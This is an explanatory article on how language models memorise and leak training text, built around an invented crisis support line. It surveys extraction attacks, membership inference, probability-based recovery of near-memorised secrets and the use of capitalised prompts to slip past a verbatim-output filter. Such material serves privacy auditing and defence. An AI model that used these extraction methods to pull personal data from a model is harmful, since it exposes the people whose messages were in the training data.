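# What it means for a language model to preserve privacy: definitions of memorisation and leakage, and the release of synthetic text

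## How training text can resurface, and the example used throughout

A language model is a program that estimates which piece of text comes next. Developers build one by adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers, the weights, until the program predicts a large body of existing text well. Much of that text comes from ordinary people, in e-mails, forum posts, medical notes and chat messages, and the model can reproduce some of it. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) queried GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on web pages, and obtained one person's full name, postal address, e-mail address, phone number and fax number. The person had put those details online as contact information for a software project. Memorised text can also appear without an attack. Carlini and colleagues found at least one memorised passage among 1,000 sample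 texts that OpenAI had released from the later GPT-3.

People who train models on personal text, or who publish what such models generate, often want to say that the result preserves privacy. But they define privacy differently, and the same published sentence can be harmless under one definition and a breach under another. A small invented example makes the differences easier to see.

### A support line with 10,000 messages

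Imagine a support line where people in difficulty exchange text messages with volunteers. Its archive holds 10,000 messages, including the ones volunteers send each other. Four items in it matter here:

- A phone number. One caller leaves a ten-digit number for a call-back. It appears in that message and nowhere else.
- Alice's divorce. Alice tells Bob, a volunteer, that she is getting a divorce. Bob's reply asks who will have custody of the children and never mentions divorce. Later Bob passes the news on to Charlie, another volunteer.
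- A disclaimer. Every message ends with the same two sentences, which say that volunteers are not doctors and that in an emergency the reader should phone the emergency services.
- A rare diagnosis. One caller mentions an age, a small town and an illness. There is no name, but only one patient fits all three.

The divorce example adapts a conversation among friends in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022), which uses the conversation to show how a secret spreads beyond the messages of the person it concerns. The setting is plausible. Brown and colleagues note that Crisis Text Line, a prominent text helpline, admitted sharing data to help a for-profit company train language models for customer service.

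The operator of the invented line wants outsiders to be able to study its work but will not publish the archive. The plan is to train a model on the 10,000 messages, have it write new ones in the same style, and publish those. The archive is then the source corpus and the new text the synthetic corpus. (There are other ways of making synthetic text, some with mathematical guarantees, but this is a common one.)

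### From probabilities to text

Language models work on tokens, which can be single characters, whole words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The word "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Once "all" is added to the text, the model computes new probabilities, and "the" gets 0.77.

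The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given", so the chance that the opening continues with "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. This product shrinks as more tokens are added, so a long passage can look improbable merely because it is long. Perplexity corrects for length. It is P^(−1/n), where P is the probability of the passage and n is the number of tokens. A model that spread its probability evenly over ten options at every step would have a perplexity of 10, and one that gave a probability of 1 to every token in the passage would have a perplexity of 1.

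If each digit of the caller's ten-digit phone number is one token, a model with no information about the number can do no better than give each digit a probability of 0.1. The whole number then has probability 10⁻¹⁰ and perplexity 10. If training on the archive has raised the probability of every digit to 0.9, the number has probability 0.9¹⁰, about 0.35, and perplexity 1.1. Anyone who typed in the words that precede the number in the original message would get the number back about one time in three. Low perplexity alone does not prove memorisation, though, since any competent model also gives low perplexity to stock phrases.

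"About one time in three" applies only if tokens are chosen partly by chance, which depends on the decoding rule. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt (the text a user supplies) always yields the same continuation. Random decoding, or sampling, draws each token according to its probability. A setting called temperature adjusts these probabilities. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, while a temperature of 10 lowers it to 0.27, almost the same as the other three words.

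The choice of decoding rule affects what leaks. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) explains that under greedy decoding, a given continuation has probability 1 or 0, because the model either always outputs it after a given prompt or never does. Under random decoding, a passage with a one-in-a-thousand chance of following some prompt has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a thousand attempts. An operator who checks only the greedy output and finds no phone number has therefore learned little about what a thousand users will get if decoding is random. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, a survey by Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), cites an experiment in which random decoding nearly doubled the risk of leakage compared with greedy decoding.

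### Why training leaves traces

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the model over an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web, and compare its prediction at each position with the token that came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. The training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty, which raises the probability of the training text. A model that reproduced every passage perfectly would have the lowest possible penalty.

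Fine-tuning continues the same process on a smaller and more specific collection of text. Developers use it, usually with further training on human ratings, to turn a pretrained model into an assistant that follows instructions. Anyone with a suitable model can also use fine-tuning to adapt it to a new kind of text. The support-line operator would fine-tune a pretrained model on the archive.

A model can memorise a single odd sentence despite all this averaging. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added the sentence "My social security number is 078-05-1120" to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small model on the result. They stopped training when the model predicted new text best, before it could overfit. Given the sentence as far as "078-", the model still completed the number under greedy decoding. It had only about 600,000 weights, too few to store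 the news articles word for word.

Repetition makes a model much more likely to reproduce a passage, and Xiong and colleagues report that models seldom memorise passages with few duplicates. On that evidence, the support-line model is nearly certain to reproduce the disclaimer, which has 10,000 copies, and very unlikely to reproduce the phone number. It could still reproduce the number, though, because GPT-2 reproduced some passages that occurred in just one training document.

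### What an outsider holds

The risk also depends on how much access the outsider has to the model. A chat window accepts text and returns text. Some interfaces also return the probability of each token, so an outsider can submit a candidate phone number and read the probability the model assigns to it, instead of waiting for the number to appear. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), a paper on one such attack, treats this kind of access as realistic both for interfaces that expose probabilities and for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. An outsider who has the weights can also examine the model's internal calculations and train it further, and no operator can limit or log the queries.

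Security researchers call access black-box when the outsider sees only inputs and outputs, and white-box when the outsider has the weights. Black-box access can be as limited as a chat window, but the black-box attacker in the GPT-2 study could compute the probability of any sequence.

Someone who downloads the support line's synthetic corpus is in a weaker position than any of these people. That reader has a fixed text and no model to prompt, so can only search the text, count words and compare. Even this can reveal something, as the figures below show.

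### Measuring an attack

The most common test is membership inference, deciding whether a given record was in the training data. A correct answer can itself do harm, because it confirms that a particular message went to a crisis line. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes the test as a game in which a referee flips a coin to choose between a record from the training data and one from outside it, then hands the record to the attacker, who has to say which kind it is.

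In practice, the attacker computes a score for each record and labels the record a member if the score exceeds a threshold. A natural score is the record's log-probability under the fine-tuned model minus its log-probability under the pretrained model it started from. The phone number above, whose probability rose from one in ten billion to one in three, would score very high.

Suppose an attacker scores eight messages. Four come from the archive and score 9, 7, 4 and 2. The other four do not, and score 8, 5, 3 and 1. The true positive rate is the share of members that the attacker correctly calls members, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that the attacker wrongly calls members. Both depend on the threshold:

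| "Member" if the score exceeds | Members caught | Non-members wrongly accused | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 25% | 0% |
| 6 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 50% | 25% |
| 2.5 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 75% |

Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it, the AUC, summarises the attack's performance in one number. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. The member scores higher in ten of the sixteen possible pairs here, so the AUC is 10/16, or 0.625. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

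In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran one of the strongest known attacks on pretrained models of up to a billion weights. With one pass over the training data, the AUC stayed below 0.7. When they trained one of the smaller models with two passes over half the data, its AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744, which suggests that fine-tuning with several passes over a small archive could also increase the risk. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) gave their attacker only synthetic text from fine-tuned models, and the attack still reached an AUC of 0.71 for film reviews and 0.66 for news articles.

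An AUC is an average, so it can obscure a high risk to a few people. Carlini and colleagues imagine an attack that is certain about 0.1% of members and guesses about everyone else. Its AUC is barely above 0.5, but in an archive of 10,000 messages it identifies ten with certainty. They also show the reverse with a simple attack on an image classifier. The attack was right 60% of the time but identified no members when they held the false positive rate to 0.1%. Many researchers therefore now report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, such as 1% or 0.1%, alongside the AUC or instead of it.

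### Canaries and privacy audits

To find leaks before publication, the operator can run a privacy audit, which attacks a model or dataset under known conditions to measure how much it leaks. Audits usually rely on canaries, which are artificial records planted in the training data. For example, in *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026) planted invented medicine names such as "Mabsartinib" in artificial patient records and then measured the perplexity of each name. Each name occurs only in copies of its own canary, so a low perplexity is evidence that the model memorised it.

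For the support line, the operator could write 200 fake messages, or canaries, with made-up phone numbers and flip a coin for each to decide whether to plant it in the training data or hold it back. After training, the operator scores all 200. If the planted numbers score no higher than the others, this attack has found no sign of memorisation. The held-back canaries have to be of the same kind as the planted ones, or a difference in scores may reflect differences between the messages rather than whether the model was trained on them. *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models* (2026) describes a collection of recorded speech in which acoustic features alone separated members from non-members with an AUC of 0.998, without any access to the model.

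Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, distinguish a model audit, in which the attacker has the fine-tuned model, from a data audit, in which the attacker has only a finite set of texts generated by the model. An operator who publishes text and keeps the model private needs the data audit most. Both audits give a lower bound on the risk, as Meeus and colleagues stress, because a better attack might find more. They also cover only the kind of secret that the canaries imitate. An operator who tests with two hundred fake phone numbers can learn something about whether the real phone number will leak, but almost nothing about whether Alice's divorce will.

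### Four things "private" can mean

Suppose the audit finds no problems and the operator announces that the synthetic corpus preserves privacy. Some people will take this to mean the model does not reproduce its training text. Others will expect differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much adding or removing one record can change the result. People who follow the theory of contextual integrity will take it to mean that information stays within the norms of the setting in which someone shared it, so that what Alice tells a volunteer goes only where such confidences may go. A data protection lawyer will want to know whether anyone can be identified. Under each definition, the operator has to ask whether publishing the synthetic corpus would leak the phone number, the divorce, the disclaimer or the diagnosis.

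## Privacy as not reproducing training text

Defining a private model as one that does not reproduce its training text has several advantages. Anyone can check whether an output matches the training text without first settling which privacy norms apply. The test also works on a finished model, so an operator can run it on a model that someone else built. When the text is private, the harm is clear, since a stranger who obtains someone's phone number can call it. Calling also confirms that the number is real, which is why Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, argue that an attacker who gets a secret after several attempts may do as much damage as one who gets it at once.

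When a model outputs a long and unusual passage word for word, that is strong evidence that it has memorised the passage. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) quotes the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, who says "the only possible explanation" is that the model has stored the passage somewhere. Extraction means getting a passage out through the model's output, while memorisation covers anything that someone could reconstruct by examining the model in any way. A model can therefore memorise a passage without ever outputting it.

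The view still needs a rule for what counts as reproduction. Researchers have proposed several since 2020, and a model can count as reproducing a message under one rule but not under another.

### Text from only a few documents

In their study of GPT-2, Carlini and colleagues wanted a definition of memorisation that excluded facts a language model should learn. For example, GPT-2 completes "My address is 1 Main Street, San Francisco CA" with 94107, a correct postcode for the city. The model has in some sense memorised the postcode, but this doesn't harm anyone's privacy.

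Their definition has two steps. A string s is extractable from a model f if there is some prompt c after which s is the most likely output of its length:

s = argmax f(s′ | c), taken over all strings s′ as long as s

The string is then k-eidetic memorised if it is extractable and appears in at most k training examples:

|{x ∈ X : s ⊆ x}| ≤ k

Here X is the training set and the bars denote the number of its members. A smaller k is more worrying. Nobody can search all possible long strings for the most likely one, so researchers use greedy decoding or another decoding rule.

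The definition counts the training examples that contain a string, not the number of times the string occurs. GPT-2's developers treated each web page as one example, so an address printed twenty times on one page has k = 1. On the support line, k would depend on what the operator treats as a record. A number that one caller leaves in ten messages has k = 10 if each message is a record, and k = 1 if a record is everything one person wrote.

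Carlini and colleagues looked for such strings by generating many texts with GPT-2 and ranking them, chiefly by how much more likely each text was under GPT-2 than under another model. They then checked 1,800 of the top-ranked texts against the training data with the help of GPT-2's creators. More than 600 were verbatim copies, and the proportion reached 67% in the best of their eighteen set-ups.

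A low k is only a proxy for sensitivity. Carlini and colleagues note that a company may mention an unreleased product in many internal documents while its name is still secret. The definition also ignores length, so a copied phrase counts as much as a copied page. It requires only that some prompt produce the text, which would make every sentence extractable, because a capable model will repeat any sentence on request. Carlini and colleagues avoided this problem by using only short prompts. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, by Cooper and colleagues, addresses it by checking whether the model produces text that was not in its training data just as often.

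### Prefix in, exact suffix out

Discoverable extraction is simpler to run, and it has become the usual test in research and in the reports that accompany new models. The tester cuts a training passage in two, gives the model the first part (the prefix) and checks whether greedy decoding produces the second part (the suffix) exactly. If the prefix has a tokens and the suffix has m, the passage z passes when

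greedy(z₁ … zₐ) = zₐ₊₁ … zₐ₊ₘ

The model's extraction rate is the share of sampled passages that pass the test. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models*, a survey by Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2024), finds that most researchers use 50 tokens for each part. Each passage needs one query, so testing ten thousand takes little compute.

The test takes little compute, but it can miss memorised text. A passage doesn't count as memorised if the output differs by even one comma. The result also depends on where the tester cuts the passage. If the prefix stops before the caller's phone number, the model has to supply ten digits, but if it stops after the seventh, the model has to supply only three. A single greedy output can also miss a passage that the model is likely to reproduce under random decoding. Hayes and colleagues show this with a passage from the training data of Pythia 12B,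 an open research model. Greedy decoding matched the first 36 tokens of the suffix, but the model ranked the correct next token second, so the output diverged from the original. With that one token corrected, greedy decoding would have reproduced the rest. The standard test therefore records the passage as not memorised, even though random decoding had a 16.2% chance of producing the complete suffix, which means a user would need about six attempts on average.

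### What an outsider can get out

Discoverable extraction gives the tester something most attackers lack, namely the real opening of the passage. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr and colleagues separate it from extractable memorisation. A training passage s is extractably memorised if an adversary without access to the training set can construct a prompt p such that

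LM(p) = s

where LM(p) is the model's output after p. The equation would be the same for discoverable memorisation, except that p would have to be the text that really precedes s.

An outsider trying to extract training text has to find prompts that work and then establish that the output is training text and not something the model made up. The difficulty of confirming this kept early figures low. According to Satvaty and colleagues, the researchers who attacked GPT-2 checked for matches by searching the web by hand, and confirmed memorisation of only about 0.00001% of the training data. Nasr and colleagues automated the check. They prompted open models with millions of five-token snippets from Wikipedia, then looked for 50-token stretches of the output in a large combined collection of training data. Between 0.1% and 1% of the output was memorised. This figure is a share of the output,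 while the GPT-2 figure is a share of the training data, so the two can't be compared directly. Nasr and colleagues concluded that earlier attacks had worked far better than anyone had been able to confirm.

Extractable memorisation describes the real threat more closely than the prefix test does, but it is harder to measure. If a tester finds nothing, the model may have memorised nothing, or the tester may have chosen poor prompts. When the source corpus is private, outputs are also harder for outsiders to check, because only the operator of the support line can look them up in the archive. An outsider who sees a plausible message about an illness may be unable to tell whether it is real, though they could check a phone number by calling it.

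### Counting the attempts

Hayes and colleagues replace the yes-or-no answer with a probability. Suppose that p is the chance that one randomly decoded output, given the prefix, is the exact suffix. The chance that n independent outputs all miss is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one hit is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Under probabilistic extraction, a tester chooses a number of attempts n and a required chance q. A passage counts as extractable if the chance of generating it at least once in n attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^n, is at least q, where p is the chance of generating it in a single attempt. The tester can compute p by running the model once over the real passage, without generating n outputs.

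A suffix with a probability of 0.001 per sample has about a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 samples, and about a 95% chance in 3,000 (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰). If the suffix is not the greedy output, greedy decoding will never produce it, so the greedy test will miss it.

Given the words before it, the model produced the caller's phone number with a probability of about 0.35, so eleven samples are enough to produce it at least once with 99% probability. Nobody supplies those words when the synthetic corpus is generated, but the model may generate them itself. If it does so in one message in 1,000, each message has a 0.00035 probability of containing the number, and a corpus of 10,000 messages has a 97% probability of containing it at least once.

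Hayes and colleagues measured the difference on 10,000 passages of e-mails from the energy company Enron that are in Pythia's training data. For the model with 2.8 billion weights, the extraction rate was 1.3% under the greedy test and 9.04% when they set no limit on the number of samples. For the 12-billion-weight model, the rate rose from 3.07% to 16.07%. The greedy test can also rank models wrongly. It gave Pythia 1B a higher extraction rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a similar model trained on the same collection, but GPT-Neo had the higher probabilistic rate at every number of attempts.

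The greedy test can also overstate the danger. If a passage counts as extractable when it has a 99.9% chance of appearing among the samples, it took more than 169 samples per passage for the 2.8-billion-weight model's extraction rate to match the greedy rate. With a 50% chance, it took more than 17. An operator who offers only random decoding and limits each user to a few queries may therefore expose less than the greedy rate suggests.

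Hayes and colleagues decline to recommend values for n and q, because a small chance of leaking a phone number matters more than a large chance of leaking a stock phrase. The number of attempts needs some limit, since random decoding from the whole vocabulary will eventually produce almost any string. Cooper and colleagues propose that "extractable" should mean near-certain to appear within a realistic number of attempts, and use 100,000 as an illustration. They contrast this with a passage that has a probability of 10⁻²¹ per attempt. At a thousand queries a second, reaching a 95% chance of extracting it would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

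### Copies with a few changes

All the definitions so far demand an exact match, and a reader would not. A passage with one dash spaced differently is still a copy. Near-verbatim extraction adds up the probabilities of every continuation v that is close enough to the suffix:

p_ε = Σ P(v | prefix), over all v with distance(v, suffix) ≤ ε

The usual distance is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Setting ε to 0 gives back the exact probability p.

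The sum is impossible to compute in full, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token suffix has more than a trillion variants with at most two substitutions. Sampling works but is slow, since a reliable estimate of a probability around 0.001 takes about 100,000 samples. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster method. It builds many continuations at once and, after each token, keeps only the twenty most probable. It then adds up the probabilities of the finished continuations that fall within five edits of the original. The total can be too low but not too high, because the method may discard some close variants along the way. It takes about as much computation as drawing twenty samples.

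They applied it to OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, using 10,000 Wikipedia passages from that data. A passage counted under the probabilistic test if each sample had at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of reproducing it.

| Share of passages extracted | Exact suffix | Up to five token edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy test | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probabilistic test | 1.42% | 2.57% |

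The same model memorised four times as much under the loosest of these rules as under the strictest. The rates stayed near zero on passages that OLMo 2 had never seen.

Averages hide some extreme cases. In Llama 2 70B, 1,606 passages of *The Great Gatsby* were extractable only when edits were allowed. For 1,289 of them, the exact text could never appear because the decoding rule restricts each choice to the 40 most likely tokens. Yet one of the 1,606 passages had an 86% chance of appearing in a slightly altered form. Many of the edits were trivial, such as a space after a dash.

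Edit distance can misjudge leaks of private text because it treats all tokens alike. If each digit is one token, a generated message with five wrong digits in the caller's phone number can still be within five edits of the original, so it counts as extracted even though the number is useless. Missing a real leak is a worse error. Satvaty and colleagues give the example of a model that is trained on the sentence "John Smith's phone number is 012345678" and then writes that somebody called John Smith yesterday and entered 012345678 into a phone. Exact and near-verbatim matching both miss this leak because the sentence around the number is new.

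### What makes models reproduce more

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found that models reproduced more training text when the model was larger, when the passage had more duplicates in the training data and when the prompt was longer. All three relationships were roughly log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase added about the same amount. Because of the effect of prompt length, a tester can raise the measured extraction rate by using longer prompts, and a person who already has most of a private message is best placed to extract the rest.

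*Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) reports the same log-linear growth with size and duplication in models of 0.1 to 6 billion weights. It also reports that among passages with few duplicates, models memorised structurally complex text less than simple text. For passages with 10 to 100 copies, the small models showed a slight trend in the opposite direction. Hayes and colleagues found that the gap between greedy and probabilistic rates widens with model size and repetition, so the standard greedy test underestimates memorisation most when both are high.

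Duplication is the influence that operators can most easily reduce. *Merlin* (2026), a paper on deduplication, cites earlier work in which deleting exact repeated strings from the training data cut verbatim memorisation about tenfold. Near-copies also contribute to memorisation. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment with planted sequences. When the training data contained ten near-copies with four tokens changed in each, a membership test recognised the original sequence with an AUC of 0.87, against 0.90 for ten exact copies. With a reasonable number of changes spread evenly through the text, the copies shared no run long enough for a typical deduplication program to detect. *Merlin* estimates that a near-duplicate contributes about 0.8 times as much as an exact one. Near-copies are common on a support line. A caller who rings five times tells much the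 same story each time in slightly different words, so a program that deletes identical strings will delete none of it.

How much training text a model reproduces also depends on how it generates text. Most language models write from left to right, but diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, in any order. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, trained one model of each kind, each with 1.1 billion weights, on the same data, then fine-tuned both on the Enron e-mails. They gave each model the 100 tokens before an e-mail address, for 3,000 addresses, and counted the addresses with at least an even chance of appearing in 10,000 attempts. The count was 213 for the left-to-right model, 16 for the diffusion model when it filled in one token at a time, and zero when it filled in everything in a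 single step.

Luo and colleagues also prove that more steps make exact recall more likely, provided that additional correct context never hurts the model's guesses and the blanks are in a fixed order. Operators who use more steps to improve quality may therefore also increase leakage. Leakage was also higher in a larger diffusion model. LLaDA-8B, which has eight billion weights and was trained on about 150 times as much text, reproduced 179 addresses. The comparison with left-to-right models may understate leakage from diffusion models, because it tests them on continuing a prefix, which is what left-to-right models learn to do. A diffusion model can use text on both sides of a gap, which someone with a redacted message would have.

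### Why an output filter is not enough

An operator might leave the model unchanged and block copied text in its output. Ippolito, Choquette and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built such a filter, called MemFree. It stores the training data's word sequences of a chosen length in a Bloom filter, a compact table that a program can search quickly but that occasionally reports a false match. Before the model outputs a token, the program checks whether that token would complete a stored sequence and, if so, makes the model use another. The finished text therefore contains no sequence of that length from the training data.

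The filter solves the problem as the exact-match definitions state it, but it changes only which token comes out, and the model's weights still hold the passage. When the filter blocks the model's first choice of token, the next choice is often a synonym, a different spelling or a change of punctuation, and the model then continues with the same content. The *Gatsby* passages are an extreme case, because a filter that looked for the full 50-token suffix would have had nothing to block in 1,289 of them.

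Users can also get around the filter, deliberately or by accident. Ippolito and colleagues tried prompts that ask for a change of style. If the prompt is all in capitals, the model may continue in capitals, and the filter then finds no match in a table of ordinary lower-case text. Satvaty and colleagues report that measured memorisation roughly doubled when Ippolito and colleagues counted approximate copies, using a threshold of 0.75 on BLEU, a score for overlapping word sequences. The threshold came from looking at examples, and it sometimes counts text that people would not consider a copy or misses text that they would.

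Choosing the length of the runs to block is a further difficulty for the support line. A filter that blocks runs of 50 tokens will let a ten-digit phone number through. One that blocks runs of ten will stop the number, but it will also block many everyday phrases, because the table doesn't distinguish secrets from ordinary wording.

### Records the model has almost memorised

A model that fails a greedy test may have memorised nothing of the passage, or it may need only one token corrected to reproduce it. Chen and Shokri (2026), in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, measure how close the model is by giving it the real text up to each position in the suffix and counting the positions where its most likely token is wrong. In their example, the training data contains "Alice's ID is 123 456 789". Given the text up to 456, greedy decoding produces 666. If the first digit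 of 666 is corrected to 7, the model then produces 89, so the suffix needs one correction.

They applied this to the last ten tokens of 7,000 passages from Pythia's training data. In the model with 6.9 billion weights, 10.5% of the endings needed no correction, and almost 19% needed one or two. Some of these endings are easy to guess, so the second figure does not measure memorisation alone. Computer code was the most exposed, with more than 40% of endings needing no correction.

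Chen and Shokri then tried to make the corrections automatically, without knowing where they were needed. Their method, membership decoding, asks at each step which token the model favours more than an ordinary model would. It takes the twenty likeliest next tokens and divides the probability of each by a figure based on a reference model, here a much smaller one from the same family:

score = P_target / (0.75 × P_reference + 0.25)

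In an invented example, the target model gives the digits 6 and 7 probabilities of 0.45 and 0.40, while the reference model gives them 0.40 and 0.05. Greedy decoding picks 6, but membership decoding picks 7, because 7 scores 0.40/0.2875, or 1.39, and 6 scores only 0.45/0.55, or 0.82. The reference model also gives 6 a high probability, which suggests that 6 is just a common continuation, whereas the high probability of 7 is specific to the target model.

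The method recovered between 5% and 9% of the endings that needed one correction, depending on the size of the model, and fewer than 1% of those that needed two. In the 6.9-billion-weight model, it recovered only about 87% of the endings that greedy decoding gets right, so an attacker would do best to run both. The method needs the probabilities of individual tokens and a reference model with the same vocabulary, so it doesn't work through a chat window that returns only text. Chen and Shokri found that returning fewer probabilities makes recovery harder.

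These success rates are modest, and drawing ten random samples or using beam search did about as well. The more important point for an operator is that a model can pass the greedy test and still be open to extraction. If the support-line model ranks every correct digit of the caller's number first except one, which it ranks second, it passes the test, but a patient attacker could still recover the number.

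### The four items

The disclaimer, with 10,000 copies in the archive, is the text the model reproduces most readily. It will pass the prefix test, appear in a few samples and survive any near-verbatim comparison. It counts for less only under the eidetic definition, because a string found in 10,000 records has k = 10,000. A single extraction rate for the whole archive may therefore mostly reflect this disclaimer, which is two sentences about doctors and emergency services. Deleting the duplicates would greatly lower this rate without protecting any caller's privacy.

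This view works best for the phone number, because it occurs in one record and anyone would call its reproduction a breach. Whether the test catches it depends on the settings. A greedy test with a 50-token suffix can miss the number if the model gets the digits right but then words the rest of the message differently. A probabilistic test on the ten digits alone would find it.

Under this definition, revealing the rare diagnosis counts as a leak only if the model reproduces its wording. The model could rephrase every sentence of the original message but keep the patient's age, town and illness. The new message would be far more than five edits from the original, but the one patient who fits those details would be as recognisable as before.

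These definitions may miss the disclosure of Alice's divorce. They cover the case where the model reproduces her message in full. But "I'm getting a divorce" is a common phrase, so a match that short is little evidence of copying. A synthetic message in which a woman called Alice asks how to tell the children that their father is moving out need not share any sentences with the archive, so none of these definitions would count it as a copy.

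## Telling memorised text from predictable text

A model can reproduce a training passage that it never memorised, because some text is easy to predict. Most models can count from 1 to 1,000 whether or not that list was in their training data. The support line's disclaimer is harder to classify. A model that writes those two sentences may have learned them from the archive, but many websites also tell readers to phone the emergency services, so it may have picked up the wording before the operator fine-tuned it.

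To tell whether a model has memorised a passage or could have predicted it anyway, a tester has to estimate how well the model would have predicted the passage without training on it. Researchers make this estimate in several ways, which differ greatly in how much computation they need and sometimes lead to opposite conclusions.

### Ranking a planted secret

Neel and Chang (2023), in *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models*, group the definitions of memorisation into three families: eidetic memorisation, exposure and counterfactual memorisation. Exposure works with a canary whose secret the tester draws at random from a known set of possibilities, so that nobody could predict it. After training, the tester ranks all the possibilities by the probability the model gives them. If R is the set of possibilities and r is the planted secret, then

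exposure(r) = log₂|R| − log₂ rank(r)

The exposure measure comes from *The Secret Sharer*, the study that planted a social security number in financial news. A nine-digit number has a billion possibilities, so if the model ranks the planted number first, its exposure is log₂ of a billion, or 29.9 bits. At rank 1,000 the exposure is 19.9 bits, and at rank 500 million it is 1 bit. The rank is the number of guesses an attacker would need when trying numbers in the model's order, so each extra bit of exposure halves the number of guesses. If the model has memorised nothing, every rank is equally likely, and an exposure of 10 bits or more has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰, about one in a thousand.

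A full ranking takes a billion probability calculations, but a sample is usually enough. If the model gives the planted number a higher probability than any of a million random ones, its exposure is probably about 20 bits or more.

The main limitation is that the tester has to plant the secret before training. Real secrets are rarely random. Suppose the model can guess the three-digit area code of the caller's phone number from the name of the town. It will then rank every local number, even those it never saw, in roughly the top thousandth of possible numbers, which gives each one about 10 bits of exposure.

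### Training with and without the record

Counterfactual memorisation applies to real records. The tester trains many models on random subsets of the data and compares those that saw a record x with those that did not:

mem(x) = average of L(A(S), x) over subsets S with x − average of L(A(S′), x) over subsets S′ without x

Here A is the training procedure and L measures how well the resulting model predicts x, for example by the share of tokens it gets right. Suppose models trained on a caller's message predict 0.9 of its tokens correctly, and models trained without it predict 0.2. The score is 0.7, so most of the performance comes from having seen the message. For the disclaimer, both figures might be 0.99, because removing one message leaves 9,999 other copies, and the score would then be zero.

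*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) presents it as an advantage that the counterfactual score automatically discounts large groups of near-identical documents and picks out rare information instead. Such groups dominate the memorised text that people find in a model's output, and other methods need special rules to filter them out. Satvaty and colleagues report that, in an experiment with 400 trained models, the highest-scoring texts were generally unconventional, such as text in capitals, tables, bullet lists and multilingual passages.

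The discount can also hide private text. If a caller leaves the same phone number in ten messages, removing any one of them changes little, so each gets a low score. To detect the memorised number, the tester would have to remove all the caller's messages together. Differential privacy also compares training with and without a record, so anyone applying it must likewise decide what counts as a record.

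The other problem is the cost of training 400 models. The same models can be used for every record in the dataset, but few organisations can train a large model more than once.

### The best an unseen text could do

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* that even the counterfactual score counts some learning as memorisation. They imagine an English speaker and a German speaker who both learn a German paragraph by heart. The German speaker relies less on memory to recite it, because they could have guessed much of it.

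Their measure, contextual memorisation, follows a model through several passes over its training data. They also train a second model on the same data without the string s. The second model's loss on s (its average penalty per token) falls at first, as the model learns the language, and later rises, as the model memorises other strings. Ghosh and colleagues take the lowest point on that curve as the best that learning alone can do:

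contextual score = (lowest loss without s − current loss with s) / lowest loss without s

The contextual score is zero until the current loss with s drops below the lowest loss reached without s. Suppose the loss without s falls to a low of 2.0 on the third pass and climbs back to 2.6 by the tenth. If the loss with s is 1.5 on the tenth pass, the contextual score is (2.0 − 1.5)/2.0, or 0.25. A counterfactual score on the same scale compares the two tenth-pass losses, which gives (2.6 − 1.5)/2.6, or 0.42. If the loss with s were 2.2 instead, s would count as memorised under the counterfactual measure but not under the contextual one.

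The choice of measure can reverse the order in which strings count as memorised. Ghosh and colleagues trained a model with seven billion weights on strings from an artificial language and tracked three strings that occurred at different frequencies. With a fixed threshold for the loss, the most frequent string counted as memorised first, on the sixth pass, and the rarest last, on the twelfth. The other two measures gave the opposite order. A frequent string shares more patterns with the rest of the data, so a model predicts it well without seeing it and needs more passes to improve on that prediction.

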